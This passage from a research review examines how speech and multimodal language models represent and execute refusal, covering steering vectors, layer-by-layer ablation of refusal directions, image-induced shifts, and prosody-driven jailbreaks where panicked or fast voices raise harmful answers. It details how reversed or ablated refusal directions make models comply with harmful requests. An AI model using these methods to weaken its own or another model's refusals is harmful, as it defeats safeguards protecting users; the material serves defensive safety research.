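| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |

Steering vectors derived from speech usually made the models less safe. Lin and colleagues explain this with t-SNE plots of Qwen2-Audio. Harmful and harmless written questions overlap in the early layers and separate in the middle ones, while spoken questions are separate at every layer. They argue that without a shared region, a vector can't move a spoken request from harmful to safe, and that the speech vectors are effectively noise. They conclude that steering speech activations is not a feasible way to make the models safer.

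The results for $\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}$ are simpler to explain, because this vector is the refusal direction in reverse. Arditi and colleagues made text models refuse harmless requests by adding the harmful average minus the harmless one, so adding the opposite should make a model refuse less. In the invented model, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}$ is (−3, −4), and adding a tenth of it lowers the projection by 0.5. The model then treats the harmful request as more harmless and answers it.

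The size of the effect supports this reading. Lin and colleagues report a balanced refusal rate, the average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused:

$$B = \frac{R_{\text{harmful}} + (1 - R_{\text{harmless}})}{2}$$

They also report $R_{\text{harmless}}$ for the three newer models, so $R_{\text{harmful}}$ can be calculated from the formula. Adding $\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}$ cut Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of harmful questions from 43.6% to 1.6% and Qwen3-Omni's from 91.6% to 31.2%. Harmful answers increased, which suggests that refusals did not fall merely because the replies became incoherent, as might happen with noise. The same vector barely changed Qwen2-Audio's score on general audio tasks, which went from 7.43 to 7.32 out of 10.

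So the failure of $\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}$ is better evidence for a usable refusal direction in speech than against one. Foo and Lee tested the direction with the correct sign in Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a harmful-minus-harmless vector from speech to harmless recordings. This raised the first-token measure $G$ by 7.24, while random vectors changed it by −0.24.

The poor results for $\mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}}$ are harder to explain, because that vector should point toward refusal. It may have been computed from too few examples. If Qwen3-Omni refused about 92% of the 100 questions used, the average for answered questions came from only about eight. The answered questions may also differ in topic from the refused ones, so that the vector partly represents topic. For Voxtral-Mini, however, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}}$ reduced harmful answers more than SARSteer did, so vectors computed from speech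 do not always fail.

### Early separation in speech

The plots show only that harmful and harmless speech differ early on, and this difference may be orthogonal to the refusal direction. That could explain why the two groups separate early even if audio connects weakly to refusal, when we would otherwise expect less separation than in text.

Wording could account for some of the difference, since even a careful rewrite adds words such as "official" to the harmless question. Qwen2-Audio's encoder processes the sound through 32 layers before the backbone receives it, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this extra processing causes the difference from text. The recordings might also differ in length, rhythm or voice in ways unrelated to harm.

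Foo and Lee first found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless prompts built from templates. Replacing the templates with naturally worded prompts reduced the effect of removing the direction by three quarters. The original direction may therefore have partly reflected differences in phrasing rather than harm.

Lin and colleagues also measured similarity with CKA, as Koduru and colleagues did. Harmful questions and their harmless versions scored 0.67 in text and 0.06 in speech. The low speech score means that two harmful questions with similar activations often have harmless versions with dissimilar ones. Sound alone might produce this result, since changing a few words can alter the length and rhythm of a recording. CKA also ignores any shift shared by all the harmless versions, so the score doesn't mean that harmful and harmless questions are farther apart in speech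 than in text along any particular direction.

A useful control would be to repeat the analysis on pairs of harmless questions that differ by just as many words. If those pairs also separated at every layer in speech, the separation would have little to do with harm.

### A vector taken from a written refusal

SARSteer obtains its vector without contrasting different recordings. Lin and colleagues ran each harmful recording through the model twice, with the same written instruction, and added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the instruction on one of the runs. The vector is the average change:

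$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}(\text{speech, instruction + refusal}) - \boldsymbol{\mu}(\text{speech, instruction})$$

Since both runs use the same recording, most differences in voice and wording cancel. The vector may still affect harmless requests, so the researchers also found the ten directions along which the activations for 100 harmless spoken questions varied most. If the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are those directions, the final vector is

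$$\mathbf{v}_{\perp} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top})\,\mathbf{v}$$

This removes the part of the vector that lies along those ten directions. For example, removing the part of (2, 1, 3) that lies along the first axis leaves (0, 1, 3).

SARSteer reduced Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 10.8% on the main test, and from 27.5% to 13.4% on spoken questions from SORRY-Bench, a broader collection of unsafe requests. The balanced refusal rate on the main test rose from 70.2% to 80.0% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% for Kimi-Audio, so the models weren't simply refusing everything. Without the step that protects harmless requests, the method reduced harmful answers by about as much, but its balanced refusal rate was lower.

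The gains were smaller on newer models. With SARSteer, Qwen2.5-Omni refused 61.2% of harmful questions, up from 43.6%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from zero to 0.8%. Refusals of harmful questions fell slightly on Qwen3-Omni (from 91.6% to 89.6%) and Voxtral-Mini (from 43.2% to 39.2%), though both models also gave slightly fewer harmful answers. If SARSteer were drawing on a strong but unused refusal mechanism, it should have done better.

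These results show that strengthening an internal signal taken from text can make speech models refuse more. This doesn't establish that speech produced too little of that signal, because steering can make a model refuse whatever the original cause of its compliance. Lin and colleagues also applied SARSteer to Qwen2, a text model, where it changed the harmful-answer rate by less than two percentage points on three tests. Qwen2 already gave few harmful answers, so SARSteer may have had a larger effect on Qwen2-Audio because there were more harmful answers to prevent, rather than because audio has a special weakness.

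Researchers could test directly whether harmful requests activate the refusal direction more weakly in speech than in text. They would give the same model each request in writing and in plain speech, then compare how strongly its activations project onto the same direction at the same layer. They would also need to compare harmless requests in both forms, to check whether speech simply shifts the projections of all requests by the same amount.

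### What images do to the refusal direction

Researchers have studied this kind of offset more closely in images. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations for a request with an image and for the same request with a written caption in place of the image. The paper calls the difference the modality-induced shift and splits it into a part along the direction between unsafe and safe text and a part perpendicular to it.

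In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, adding an image generally shifted the model's internal representation of a request toward that of safe text. A classifier trained on text labelled as safe about 70% of the unsafe requests that included images. When the model answered an unsafe request, the average shift had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction toward safe text, compared with below 0.2 when it refused. Even a blank image caused a shift toward safety, so the content of the picture was not the only cause.

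Zou and colleagues then removed the part of the shift along the safety direction and left the rest alone. With $\mathbf{s}$ as the direction toward safe text, scaled to length one, the corrected activation is

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \big[(\mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{caption}}) \cdot \mathbf{s}\big]\,\mathbf{s}$$

On FigStep, a test that presents harmful instructions as pictures of text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's non-refusal rate fell from 62.4% to 8.5%, while its image-understanding score stayed the same. This is good evidence that the component of a shift along a safety direction can weaken refusal, and that the model can keep the information in the rest of the shift when that component is removed.

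However, the correction may do more than undo the effect of the image. On another test, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 49.2% of requests in text and 69.3% of requests that used pictures of text. The correction reduced the rate for pictures of text to 39.7%, below the rate for text. With ordinary pictures, the model failed to refuse 45.4% of requests before any correction, so a shift toward the safe side does not always make a model refuse less than it would with text.

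The offset that D'Incà and colleagues found in newer models, such as Gemma 3, pointed toward refusal instead. It caused trouble when they tried to strengthen refusal by amplifying each activation's existing projection:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$$

Safe images already had a positive projection onto the refusal direction, so the method pushed them further toward refusal. When it was applied at one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them. The full method, MARS, first subtracts the average activation for images of random colours and then steers only the activations that still point toward refusal. In Qwen3-VL, MARS raised refusal of jailbreaks presented as video by 59.4%.

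Some of the apparent improvement from subtracting the average depends on how one measures separation. D'Incà and colleagues measured it as the difference in cosine similarity to $\mathbf{r}$. Suppose $\mathbf{r}$ is (1, 0), an unsafe image has activation (12, 1) and a safe one has (8, 1). Both activations are nearly parallel to $\mathbf{r}$, so their cosine similarities differ by only 0.004. Subtracting an average of (10, 0) gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1), whose cosine similarities differ by 1.79. The difference in projection onto $\mathbf{r}$ is 4 before and after, because subtracting the same vector from both activations doesn't change the difference between them.

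Subtracting an average corrects where the two groups lie relative to a threshold, but it doesn't move them apart. That correction may be enough for some models. For speech, one could compute the equivalent average from harmless recordings, separately for each kind of delivery. If angry speech lowered every projection by the same amount, subtracting the average for angry speech and adding the average for plain speech would restore refusal without making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests because they sound angry.

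The two image studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and measured the offset in different ways. But they give no reason to expect speech to shift every model the same way. Differences between models would fit the earlier results, where SALMONN refused spoken requests far less than written ones and Gemini 3 Pro refused them more.

### Harmful and harmless requests moving closer together

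A change of average cannot repair refusal if harmful and harmless requests have moved toward each other. The gap between the groups along the refusal direction is

$$S = (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

For text in the invented model, the harmful average is (6, 4), the harmless average is (3, 0), and $S$ is 5.0. Suppose that in speech the harmless average stays the same but the harmful average moves to (4.5, 2). The difference between them is then (1.5, 2), which has the same direction as before but half the length. $S$ falls to 2.5, and the average harmful request lies on the threshold of 4.3.

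Measuring the angle between the text and speech directions would miss this problem, because the formula for $\mathbf{r}$ scales the difference to length one and so gives (0.6, 0.8) in both cases. A score based only on ranking can also miss it, because the harmful requests may still all lie above the harmless ones. Foo and Lee used a ranking score when they found that harmful and harmless speech were almost perfectly separable in Qwen2.5-Omni, so their result doesn't show whether the gap is smaller than in text. The gap may also vary between layers, and one that shrank in the middle of the backbone might recover by the end.

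*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that, in models that accept more than text, non-text inputs reduced the usable separation between harmful and harmless requests along a refusal direction aligned with text. Stronger drift was consistently associated with weaker separation and with attacks that succeeded more often.

The researchers then estimated the drift caused by the type of input and counteracted it with a correction of fixed strength, which restored the separation and made the models safer. If such a correction is the same for every input, it can't change $S$ at the layer where researchers apply it, but it can change $S$ in later layers, because they don't transform all activations in the same way. This fits another of the paper's results, that the corrected models regained their ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs as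 processing continued.

The paper's abstract reports these findings for multimodal inputs in general and does not mention speech. The findings make compression a plausible cause of the speech–text gap, and the intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. But an image differs from its caption much more than an angry recording differs from a calm one, so applying the result to delivery would require evidence that a change of voice also reduces $S$.

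### The same request in several voices

*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* comes closest to the measurement needed to test the drift explanation. Its main experiment kept the words of 95 harmful requests fixed and changed only the synthetic delivery. A separate analysis measured how strongly Qwen2-Audio's activations projected onto a refusal direction. The table includes the four deliveries for which the paper gives results from both the experiment and the analysis.

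| Delivery | Projection | Harmful answers (out of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.42 | 4 |
| Fast | −0.18 | 32 |
| Commanding | −0.24 | 29 |
| Panicked | −0.31 | 38 |

Neutral speech had the highest projection onto the refusal direction and the fewest harmful answers, and panicked speech had the lowest projection and the most harmful answers. Between fast and commanding speech, the style with the higher projection drew more harmful answers, but by only three, and the commanding recordings used a different speaker. Written requests drew four harmful answers, the same as neutral speech, so the rise in harmful answers came from changes in delivery, not from the switch from text to speech.

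The six deliveries in the full experiment, which also included angry and whispered speech, tended to succeed on the same requests. If their successes had been independent, about 84 of the 95 requests would have drawn a harmful answer in at least one delivery, but only 44 did. One would expect this if the model refuses some requests by such a small margin that almost any unfavourable shift defeats refusal, and others by a margin too large for any of the shifts to overcome. Differences between topics could produce the same pattern.

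The projections are weaker evidence than the counts. They come from a separate set of 200 examples, so we can't check whether the requests whose projection fell most were also the ones the model answered. They are averages without any measure of spread. They also lack a comparison with harmless requests in the same voices, so a panicked voice might shift harmful and harmless requests by the same amount. The change from positive to negative has no special meaning, because refusal does not necessarily begin at zero.

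The paper's description of its internal analysis also has a problem. To choose a part of the model to study, the researchers ranked 784 attention heads (units that copy information between positions), which they count as 28 heads in each of 28 layers. But Cheng and colleagues plotted activations from layer 31 of the same model, which a 28-layer model would not have. The paper calls its internal analysis exploratory.

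The behavioural result conflicts with those of Feng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who found that changes of delivery mostly made Qwen2-Audio safer. The studies used different synthesisers, requests and judges, but it isn't obvious why these differences would turn a small decrease in harmful answers into a roughly ninefold increase. In a small test with human speakers, 25 of 60 panicked recordings drew harmful answers, which suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on synthetic speech.

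The evidence for a similar effect in GPT-4o is weak. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one of the six deliveries for 15.8% of requests, compared with 2.1% for neutral speech alone. But six independent tries, each with a 2.1% chance of a harmful answer, would produce at least one for about 12% of requests.

If panic does lower the projection, the cause could be the distress it conveys rather than its unfamiliar sound. The researchers suggest that a model may treat distress as a sign that the speaker urgently needs help. Requests about self-harm were the most likely to succeed, with 10 of 15 drawing a harmful answer in at least one delivery. But fast speech raised the number of harmful answers almost as much as panic did, and it is a much less clear sign of distress.

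### Testing the component itself

The correction that Zou and colleagues used on images would work as a test of delivery, with a plain recording in place of the caption. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{edited}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{plain}}$ at the last position before the reply, where both recordings have finished and there is no need to match their timing. Researchers could then construct two new activations:

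$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{restored}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{edited}} - (\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{lowered}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{plain}} + (\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$$

The restored activation is the edited recording's activation with its projection onto the refusal direction set back to the plain recording's value, so it keeps all the changes the edit made perpendicular to that direction. The lowered activation is the plain recording's activation with its projection set to the edited recording's value, so it has none of those perpendicular changes.

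Suppose a speaker in the invented model is both hurried and in a noisy room, so the two shifts from the opening example add up to (−9.2, 4.4). The request's activation moves from (6, 3) to (−3.2, 7.4), its projection falls from 6.0 to 4.0, and the model answers. The restored activation is (−2, 9), with a projection of 6.0, and the lowered one is (4.8, 1.4), with a projection of 4.0. If the refusal direction explains the failure, the model should refuse with the restored activation and answer with the lowered one, even though the restored activation is much farther from the plain recording's activation than the lowered one is.

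The test needs a control that makes changes of the same size along random directions, because *SPIRIT* found that almost any interference could repair the damage from optimised noise. It also needs harmless requests in the same voices. Restoring the projections for these requests should leave the model about as likely to refuse them as it was in plain speech. If refusals of harmless requests rose sharply, the intervention would be making the model more likely to refuse in general rather than correcting a mistake about harm.

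## Which parts of the model does refusal of speech depend on?

Adding a refusal vector can make a speech model refuse, but it doesn't show which parts of the model its ordinary refusals depend on. To find out whether refusal of a spoken request depends on the audio components or the text backbone, Foo and Lee removed the refusal direction from one part of a speech model at a time and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse fell.

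They collected 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, 498 of them from AdvBench, and used a speech synthesiser to read them all in one voice. They then used a fixed set of templates to pair each request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware is paired with a question about how security staff contain it.

A direction computed from these pairs might only reflect their topics. To check for this, Foo and Lee left four of the categories, including drugs and fraud, out of the computation and tested the direction on the 238 pairs in those four. They also repeated the main tests, leaving out one category at a time.

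The main model was Qwen2.5-Omni. The other four were Audio Flamingo 3 (which has the same Qwen2.5 backbone), Voxtral-Mini, and two models built on Llama-3.1, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio. A sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, refused almost nothing to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove.

### Removing the direction one layer at a time

The outcome is the first-token margin $G$ introduced earlier. A model converts the scores of all its tokens into probabilities with the same divisor, so the margin is also the logarithm of a ratio:

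$$G(x) = \log \frac{P(R \mid x)}{P(C \mid x)}$$

The margin for a request $x$ is $\ln\frac{P(R \mid x)}{P(C \mid x)}$, where $P(R \mid x)$ is the probability that the reply begins with a refusal opener and $P(C \mid x)$ is the probability that it begins with a compliant one. The harmful test requests had an average margin of 6.85 in Qwen2.5-Omni. At that value, a refusal opener is about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Lowering the margin by 1 divides this ratio by 2.7, and lowering it by 7 divides the ratio by about 1,100.

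Foo and Lee used a slightly modified form of ablation:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \rho\,\big(\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}\big) \qquad\qquad \Delta G = G_{\text{ablated}} - G_{\text{normal}}$$

The factor $\rho$ stretches the activation back to its original length. In the invented model from earlier sections, it stretches the ablated request (2.4, −1.8) to about (5.4, −4.0). The researchers ablated every position in the sequence, but only one layer per run. Arditi and colleagues had removed a single direction from all layers at once, so their result shows that a model needs the direction but doesn't show in which layers.

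| Intervention in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in $G$ |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Backbone layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Backbone layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Backbone layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Backbone layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Backbone layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Whole encoder output set to zero | −4.7 |

Ablation at layer 16 lowered the average margin to −0.25, just below zero. The effect was largest between layers 15 and 18 and was still about half its maximum at layer 26. Leaving out one category at a time gave similar results, with a change of −7.53 at layer 16.

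This position fits the layer ranges that Yang and colleagues found in the same model. Refusal depends most on the layers after those that separate commands by meaning (7 to 14) and before those that prepare the reply (from about 21).

Removing a direction in the last few layers may only stop the model from writing the usual first words of a refusal, such as "I", without affecting what causes it to refuse. Because of this possibility, Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of each model's layers when they chose their refusal directions. In a 28-layer backbone, this rule would exclude layer 26 but not the peak. The same explanation could account for why *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that ablation at the final layer alone eliminated refusal in text models.

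### What happens before the backbone

Removing the direction at the projector had little effect on the margin in Voxtral (−0.004), DeSTA (−0.07) or Ultravox (+0.40). In Ultravox, removing it at backbone layer 20 lowered the margin by 7.69.

The audio components still matter. Setting the encoder's entire output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 on a sample of 16 clips, since the model then received no request. The projector test covers only the directions that Foo and Lee tried, which they computed after averaging all the vectors in a clip, and averaging discards the order of the sounds. Whether a sentence is harmful usually depends on how its words combine, and the backbone has not yet combined them at this point. The word vectors that enter a text model would probably give a similar result, so a small effect at the projector is poor evidence of a weak link between audio and refusal.

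The researchers also tried removing a direction inside the encoder. Only 2% to 3% of the removed component remained after the encoder's last steps, so they rightly treat the result as uninformative.

The encoder result also helps to interpret the large effect at layer 16. Taking away one direction there lowered the margin by more than taking away the whole request did, although the samples differ. If ablation only hid the harm from the model, it should not make refusal less likely than silence does. Ablation sets the projection to zero, which need not be the value for a harmless request. In the invented model, harmless requests project to 1.8 on average, so ablation makes a request look more harmless than a typical harmless one. Moving the projection to the harmless average instead would be a fairer test:

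$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{neutral}} = \mathbf{h} - \big[(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot \mathbf{r}\big]\,\mathbf{r}$$

This would bring the plain spoken request in the invented model from 6.0 down to 1.8.

### One direction for text and speech

Foo and Lee then computed a second refusal direction by giving the same requests to the backbone as text, bypassing the audio components. Removing this text direction at layer 16 while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. In the reverse test, removing the speech direction had 73% of the text direction's effect on written requests. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76.

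The difference between 0.99 and 0.73 is roughly what one would expect if only the text direction mattered for refusal. Suppose $G$ rises in proportion to the activation's component along a direction $\mathbf{g}$. Removing a direction $\mathbf{r}$ then changes it by

$$\Delta G = -(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{r})(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{r})$$

Suppose also that $\mathbf{g}$ is the text direction, and that the activations of harmful requests lie along the text direction when written and along the speech direction when spoken. For a spoken request, removing either direction has the same effect, a ratio of 1.00. For a written request, the ratio of the speech direction's effect to the text direction's is only 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. A real model is not this simple, and 0.58 is well below 0.73. But the asymmetry suggests that the speech direction combines the text direction with something that has little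 to do with refusal, perhaps a feature of the recordings.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, at least, speech and text activations share enough for a direction taken from text to remove refusal from speech, although Lin and colleagues concluded that the two differ too much for text steering methods to work on audio. Studies of other inputs have found similar overlap. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports a refusal direction common to all the kinds of input it tested, although it also finds that the refusal vector shrinks in the middle layers. D'Incà and colleagues found that text directions also worked on images.

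Qwen2.5-Omni's design may make this transfer unusually easy. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* suggests that speech and text occupy overlapping regions of the backbone's input space because the model passes its encoder's output to the backbone without compressing it. Foo and Lee report the transfer test only for this model, so the result may not hold for models whose projectors compress speech.

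The backbone may also be working from an internal transcript. Every recording was a word-for-word reading of a written request, so a model that turns speech into something like text would reuse its text direction. To check whether shared wording explained the result, the researchers reworded 47 requests so that they shared few words with the originals. Ablation still had 0.75 of its usual effect. This rules out a direction tied to particular words, but not an internal transcript, because a model can transcribe a reworded request just as well. Billa found that the speech models tested needed their internal text representations to do their tasks, which did not include refusal.

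Refusal through an internal transcript would also fit Qwen2.5-Omni's steady refusals in the emotion study, where the words stayed the same.

### Readable at layer 8 but barely used there

To find where harmful requests can be distinguished from harmless ones, Foo and Lee measured the AUROC of the projection at each layer, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was at least 0.997 at every backbone layer they tested, including layer 8. But removing the direction at layer 8 had only about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16, a difference that probes alone would not have revealed.

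*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives two general reasons for such a mismatch. A probe may detect something that only accompanies the property it is meant to detect, and later layers may never use the information it finds. Both could apply here. The harmless requests all came from templates, so the probe could succeed by recognising template wording rather than harm.

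Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe can depend heavily on features that have little influence on a text model's answer. They studied a probe that predicts whether Google's Gemma-2-9B will answer "true" or "false" to a factual statement. They split the model's activations into thousands of small features, then removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed the answer for only 6%, even though it shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared features did. Removing random features changed the answer for 1%.

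The same caution applies to *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). In six speech models, a probe could still detect risk from the middle and late layers when a harmful recording had drawn an unsafe answer. This result can't establish whether refusal normally depends on the signal the probe detected.

The effect at layer 8 may also be small because later layers restore what ablation removed, a process called self-repair. Foo and Lee therefore removed each layer's own direction from layers 8 to 15 at once. The margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the effect at layer 16 in the same run. The early layers might therefore matter together even though no single one seems to.

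However, the group included layer 15, which has a large effect when ablated alone. Ablating layer 15 also removes whatever the earlier layers wrote along that layer's direction, so the other seven ablations may have added little. The researchers acknowledge that this test can't isolate self-repair. Ablating the group only up to layer 13 would be more informative. If the margin still fell by several points, the early layers would matter as a group. If it fell by only a few tenths of a point, the signal at layer 8 would probably have little to do with refusal.

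An experiment on a text model shows why a layer's individual effect can be misleading. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests after each layer's own direction was ablated at all 32 layers. Layer 12 had the strongest effect alone, but compliance was still 98% when it was left intact and only the other 31 were ablated, so no single layer was necessary. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the peak around layer 17 therefore shows where removing one direction weakens refusal most, which isn't necessarily where the model computes refusal.

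In Ultravox and DeSTA, which also have Llama-3.1 backbones, the largest effect came at layer 20 rather than layer 12. The text experiment counted changed answers instead of measuring the margin, so the difference in layers is not good evidence that speech delays refusal.

### How much of the effect concerns harm

The template wording affects the main result as well as the probes. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless questions, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, well below the magnitude of 3.55 they required to include a layer in the important band. The order of the layers stayed the same, with a change of only −0.03 at layer 8.

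The smaller figure may be too low because the new harmless questions came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. If such questions trigger part of the model's refusal response, subtracting their average also removes some of the signal that drives refusal. In tests with two more synthetic voices, ablation lowered the margin by 2.86 and 2.93 for the safe XSTest questions and by 6.75 and 7.58 for unsafe ones, which suggests that the safe questions do trigger part of that response. The effect of harm itself on this measure could therefore lie anywhere between the smaller figure and the larger one.

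The random directions used as a control do little to settle this, because activations have almost no component along them to remove. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average change was at most 0.02.

A stricter control used directions computed from two groups of harmless requests that differ in wording or topic but not in harm. Across eight such directions, the average change was 0.47 and the largest was 1.89, slightly more than the 1.79 left after the switch to natural questions. Foo and Lee consider this control ambiguous by the rule they set in advance, and describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than as a pure measure of harm.

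### From the first word to the answer

A change in the first word matters for safety only if the rest of the reply changes too. Foo and Lee had each model write full answers during ablation and counted how many refusals became harmful answers. They had decided in advance that a model must refuse at least 70% of the harmful requests and answer at least 80% of the harmless ones to meet a minimum standard of safety. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral did not meet it.

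| Model | Harmful requests refused before ablation (%) | Average $G$ before ablation | Change in $G$ | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0 |

The margin fell by a similar amount in Qwen2.5-Omni and Ultravox, but ablation turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni and 10% in Ultravox. Ultravox started with a much higher margin. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves Ultravox at about 5.4, still strongly in favour of refusal, and DeSTA at about 2.2. The other three models end up below zero. The starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so this subtraction is only a rough guide, but it would explain why Ultravox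 and DeSTA, the two Llama-based models, kept refusing. DeSTA also receives a written transcript alongside the audio, so its refusals of speech may partly be refusals of text.

The margin also predicts the full reply less reliably when it is close to zero. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of $G$ matched the judgement of the full reply in 97% of cases where the margin was more than 3 points from zero, but in 70% of cases for the harmful requests under ablation, whose margins are close to zero.

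*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in text models pushed toward refusing factual questions. Nearly every reply opened with refusal words, but only about a third ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer.

### Evidence against a general weak link

The link between clean speech and refusal is strong in at least one speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni. It refused every harmful request in this test. Its refusals depended on a direction in the backbone, and the direction computed from text worked almost as well as the one computed from speech.

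This result supports the earlier suggestion that text training alone can teach a model to refuse speech. The training-data explanation is then incomplete unless it also covers why a clean recording would activate that direction but an angry or noisy one would not.

Speech may still produce a weaker signal than text. The transfer results are fractions of each input's own effect, so they would look the same even if speech produced a signal half as strong as text does. Testing this would require the direct comparison of written and spoken requests proposed earlier.

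The choice of models also limits the conclusion. An ablation study needs models that refuse, so it tends to leave out the ones where a weak link is most likely. The study excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing, and did not test SALMONN, which refuses written requests far more often than spoken ones. A weak link could still explain failures in models like these.

### Changes of delivery

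All the speech in the study was synthetic. Foo and Lee repeated the contrast between layer 16 and the projector with three more voices and got the same pattern, but they did not vary emotion, speed or background noise. They measured how much refusal depends on the direction when the delivery is plain, but did not measure whether changing the delivery reduces the signal along it. The exploratory analysis in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* still comes closest to measuring that.

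The study also did not include MiniCPM-o or SALMONN 13B, the models in which a change of delivery most clearly increased harmful answers. It did include Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA, but both had barely responded to emotion in the emotion study. No independent replication or published reply has appeared so far.

Information about delivery can reach the later layers of a backbone, so it could in principle affect refusal there. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four speech models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, on recordings in which the words stayed the same while the emotion or intonation changed. Emotion or intonation was readable from the late layers in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and recordings. In most combinations, though, the models used this information less in their answers than when a written note described the delivery.

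The researchers then added the average difference between two deliveries to a late-layer activation, which moved the answers in the expected direction in every test. So delivery information that a model mostly ignores can still affect its output when strengthened. But the model only had to name an emotion or tell a question from a statement, so nobody knows whether the same intervention would change a refusal.

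In Qwen2-Audio and the original Qwen-Audio, information about a speaker's emotion or gender seems to reach the text positions only in later layers. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced recordings with silence and then restored the original activations at the text positions, one layer at a time. Restoring early layers barely helped the models answer questions about emotion or gender, but restoring layers from about 18 onward largely recovered the right answer. Recovery came much earlier in Voxtral and was gradual in DeSTA. The layers where delivery could interfere with refusal may therefore differ from model to model.

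The first-token margin could help measure such interference even when the effect is too small to change any answers. Suppose an angry reading lowered the average margin in Qwen2.5-Omni by nearly half, from 6.85 to 3.85. Refusal openers would still be about 47 times as likely as compliant ones, so the refusal rate might stay at 100%.

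## Can a model recognise harmful speech and still not refuse it?

A fall in the first-token margin would show that an angry voice had weakened refusal, but not why. The voice might have stopped the model from recognising the request as harmful. Or the model might have recognised the harm and answered anyway, because refusing depends on a separate signal that the voice weakened. Refusal rates don't show which failure occurred, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded text prompts, notes that the two need different remedies: more or better safety data if the model no longer recognises harm, or a repair to the link between recognition and refusal if it does. The researchers tried to tell the two failures apart with a probe but withdrew the attempt.

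### Two directions in text models

The best evidence that recognition and refusal are separate comes from text. In a chat model's prompt, a few fixed markers follow the user's request and introduce the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that deleting these markers made models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

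At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to, using a score such as

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

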